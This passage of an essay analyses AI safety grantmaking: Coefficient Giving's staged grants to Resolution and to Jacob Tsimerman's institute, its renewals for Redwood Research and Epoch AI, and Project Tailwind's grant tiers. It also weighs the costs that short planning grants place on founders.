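Even this grant is partly staged. Resolution gets a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving can hold back about a third of the money if Irving can't recruit enough people. A tentative grant can make recruitment look harder than it is, but this one avoids that problem because candidates know most of the money is already committed. The published conditions don't cover whether the research is working, though. Such a condition would be hard to write because Resolution also counts evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result, so the condition would have to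 distinguish failures that produce such evidence from those that don't.

In the second example, which was smaller and faster, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes a plan to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers. Tsimerman had already taken leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

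Twelve days is too short for much investigation, but a slower process might not have found much more. Nobody needed to check whether Tsimerman was a good mathematician or could attract others. The open questions are whether professors will keep working on AI safety after they go home and whether what they produce will be useful. Funders will learn much more about the first question from a semester than from a plan. Both Coefficient Giving and Hemmadi call the $10 million an initial grant, so it may be a pilot. It is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI that year.

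The risk in both cases is that a funder can feel equally confident whether or not its confidence is justified. In the worked example, a funder that believes the chance of success is 0.8 skips planning. If the true chance is 0.3, it loses $100,000 on average on each large grant, and without a planning stage it doesn't find out until it has spent the money. Coefficient Giving made both grants only months ago, and it hasn't published its estimate of either project's chances or what would have led it to say no.

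Most of the other very large grants that Coefficient Giving described in September went to organizations it had already funded. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which it had long supported, and a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Epoch's renewal was more than double what it had received in the previous four years combined. In these cases, earlier and smaller grants had served the purpose of a planning grant while also paying for useful research.

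### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers grants in three sizes, so founders can start with a small grant or a large one. Coefficient Giving describes the problem as a set of basic safety jobs that nobody is responsible for, comparable to those of accident investigators in aviation and independent auditors in finance.

| | Pre-seed | Seed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $200,000 to $2 million | $2 million to $20 million | $20 million to over $200 million |
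| Length | 9 to 18 months | 18 to 36 months | Not stated |
| Purpose | Develop the idea, build a team and test the approach, usually through a research or planning grant | Launch an organisation and expand it | Set up an organisation with an outstanding founding team, or expand one with a strong record |
| Legal form | An individual can apply | The founders need a legal entity, or a sponsor, soon | Not stated |

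Founders who are ready for a larger grant can apply for it directly. This roughly matches the worked example, where planning grants suit projects that staff are unsure about and immediate commitment suits those they already believe in. Founders on a planning grant can also apply for more as soon as the work is going well, possibly within three months. In the table of delays, with three years left and a 50% chance of success, three months of planning still beat paying at once by $77,000, while nine months did worse by $190,000. Applying early therefore helps the strongest projects most, provided that staff have time to read the application.

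Tailwind's planning grants are far larger than the one Percy Liang received in 2017. Liang's $25,000 was an eighth of Tailwind's minimum, and the top of Tailwind's planning range is higher than the four-year research grant Liang received afterward. The comparison is a little unfair because Liang already had a Stanford salary and students, whereas a Tailwind founder may need to replace a salary and pay a team.

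Planning has also become more expensive relative to the grant that follows. Liang's planning grant was about 2% of the next grant, while Tailwind's minimum and maximum planning grants are each a tenth of the corresponding seed grant. If planning cost a tenth of the large grant in the worked example, it would cost $130,000 instead of $40,000. With a 30% chance of success, three years left and a nine-month delay, planning would still gain $96,000 per proposal. A slightly longer delay or a less reliable answer would eliminate that gain.

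A funder could also find it hard not to renew a $2 million planning grant. By the time it runs out, the founder may have hired several people, and refusing further money would mean closing an organisation. Coefficient Giving has the same difficulty at a larger scale with its Launchpad Funds in global health, where a pre-seed grant can reach $10 million. The smaller a planning grant is, the easier it is for everyone to accept that the project should not continue.

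Some of the ways Tailwind saves staff time put applicants at a disadvantage. Founders with promising proposals get a short pitch meeting, and staff aim to decide and pay quickly afterwards. But Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every submission. It automatically removes submissions that aren't about catastrophic risks from AI or that its software flags as AI-generated, and it may close the call if it receives too many. The software could wrongly flag proposals that people wrote themselves, and applicants who hear nothing can't tell whether that happened.

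### What starting small costs the recipient

Coefficient Giving particularly wants founders who now work at leading AI companies. To take a planning grant, they would have to leave a well-paid job for nine to 18 months of guaranteed income and an organisation that may never open. They may be risking a career for a grant that is a small part of the funder's budget. People can take this risk more easily if they have savings or a post to return to, as Liang had at Stanford. A programme that offers only short grants may therefore end up choosing only among such people.

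Higher pay helps with part of this. Coefficient Giving wants Tailwind budgets to include competitive salaries and considers pay a problem it can usually solve. Resolution has $160 million and pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, but it still won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. A long commitment may matter more than a slightly higher salary to someone with a family or a mortgage.

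Short grants can also affect what people choose to study. Braun thinks job and funding incentives in AI safety work against ambitious research. Someone who needs another grant in nine months has good reason to choose a question that will give them presentable results by then. Larger grants delay this pressure but don't remove it, because their recipients eventually need renewals too.

Looking for the next position takes time away from research. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* describes several years of applying for short research jobs, including several months of mostly unsuccessful applications in AI safety. Applying meant reading many mentors' pages and project descriptions. Garg was applying for jobs and fellowships, not planning grants, but people who live on grants have to do the same work when a field depends on short funding.

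Some funders have made the first application very short. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, has an application meant to take under an hour for anyone who already has a project idea. Astralis aims to reply within four weeks and decide within eight, on grants that mostly range from $100,000 to $2 million. Open Philanthropy once went further. In 2015, Karnofsky described its staff writing the case for each grant themselves, from existing conversations and documents, so that recipients didn't have to produce new ones. This saves applicants work, but a funder that is short of staff can't easily do it.

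Quick funding lets people act on an idea before they lose interest or take another job, though they may have little time to prepare. In *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*, keesbrinkmans (2026) describes learning that a funder had said yes and deciding to open a two-week programme for would-be founders a week later, on another continent. The organisers received five sign-ups in the first two days, three of them spam, but ended up with 30 participants and turned away good candidates. The programme had not yet begun, so it is too early to know whether any participants will start an organisation.

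For someone on a planning grant, the riskiest time is between the end of the first grant and the decision on the second. An ordinary grant can take six months to arrive, so a founder with nine months of money would have to apply after three, with a third of the planning done, to be sure of avoiding a gap in income. The funder could prevent this by paying the founder's salary until it decides. In the worked example, two extra months at $15,000 a month would cost $30,000, far less than the $426,000 that planning was worth. The founder could also finish the plan before having to defend it.
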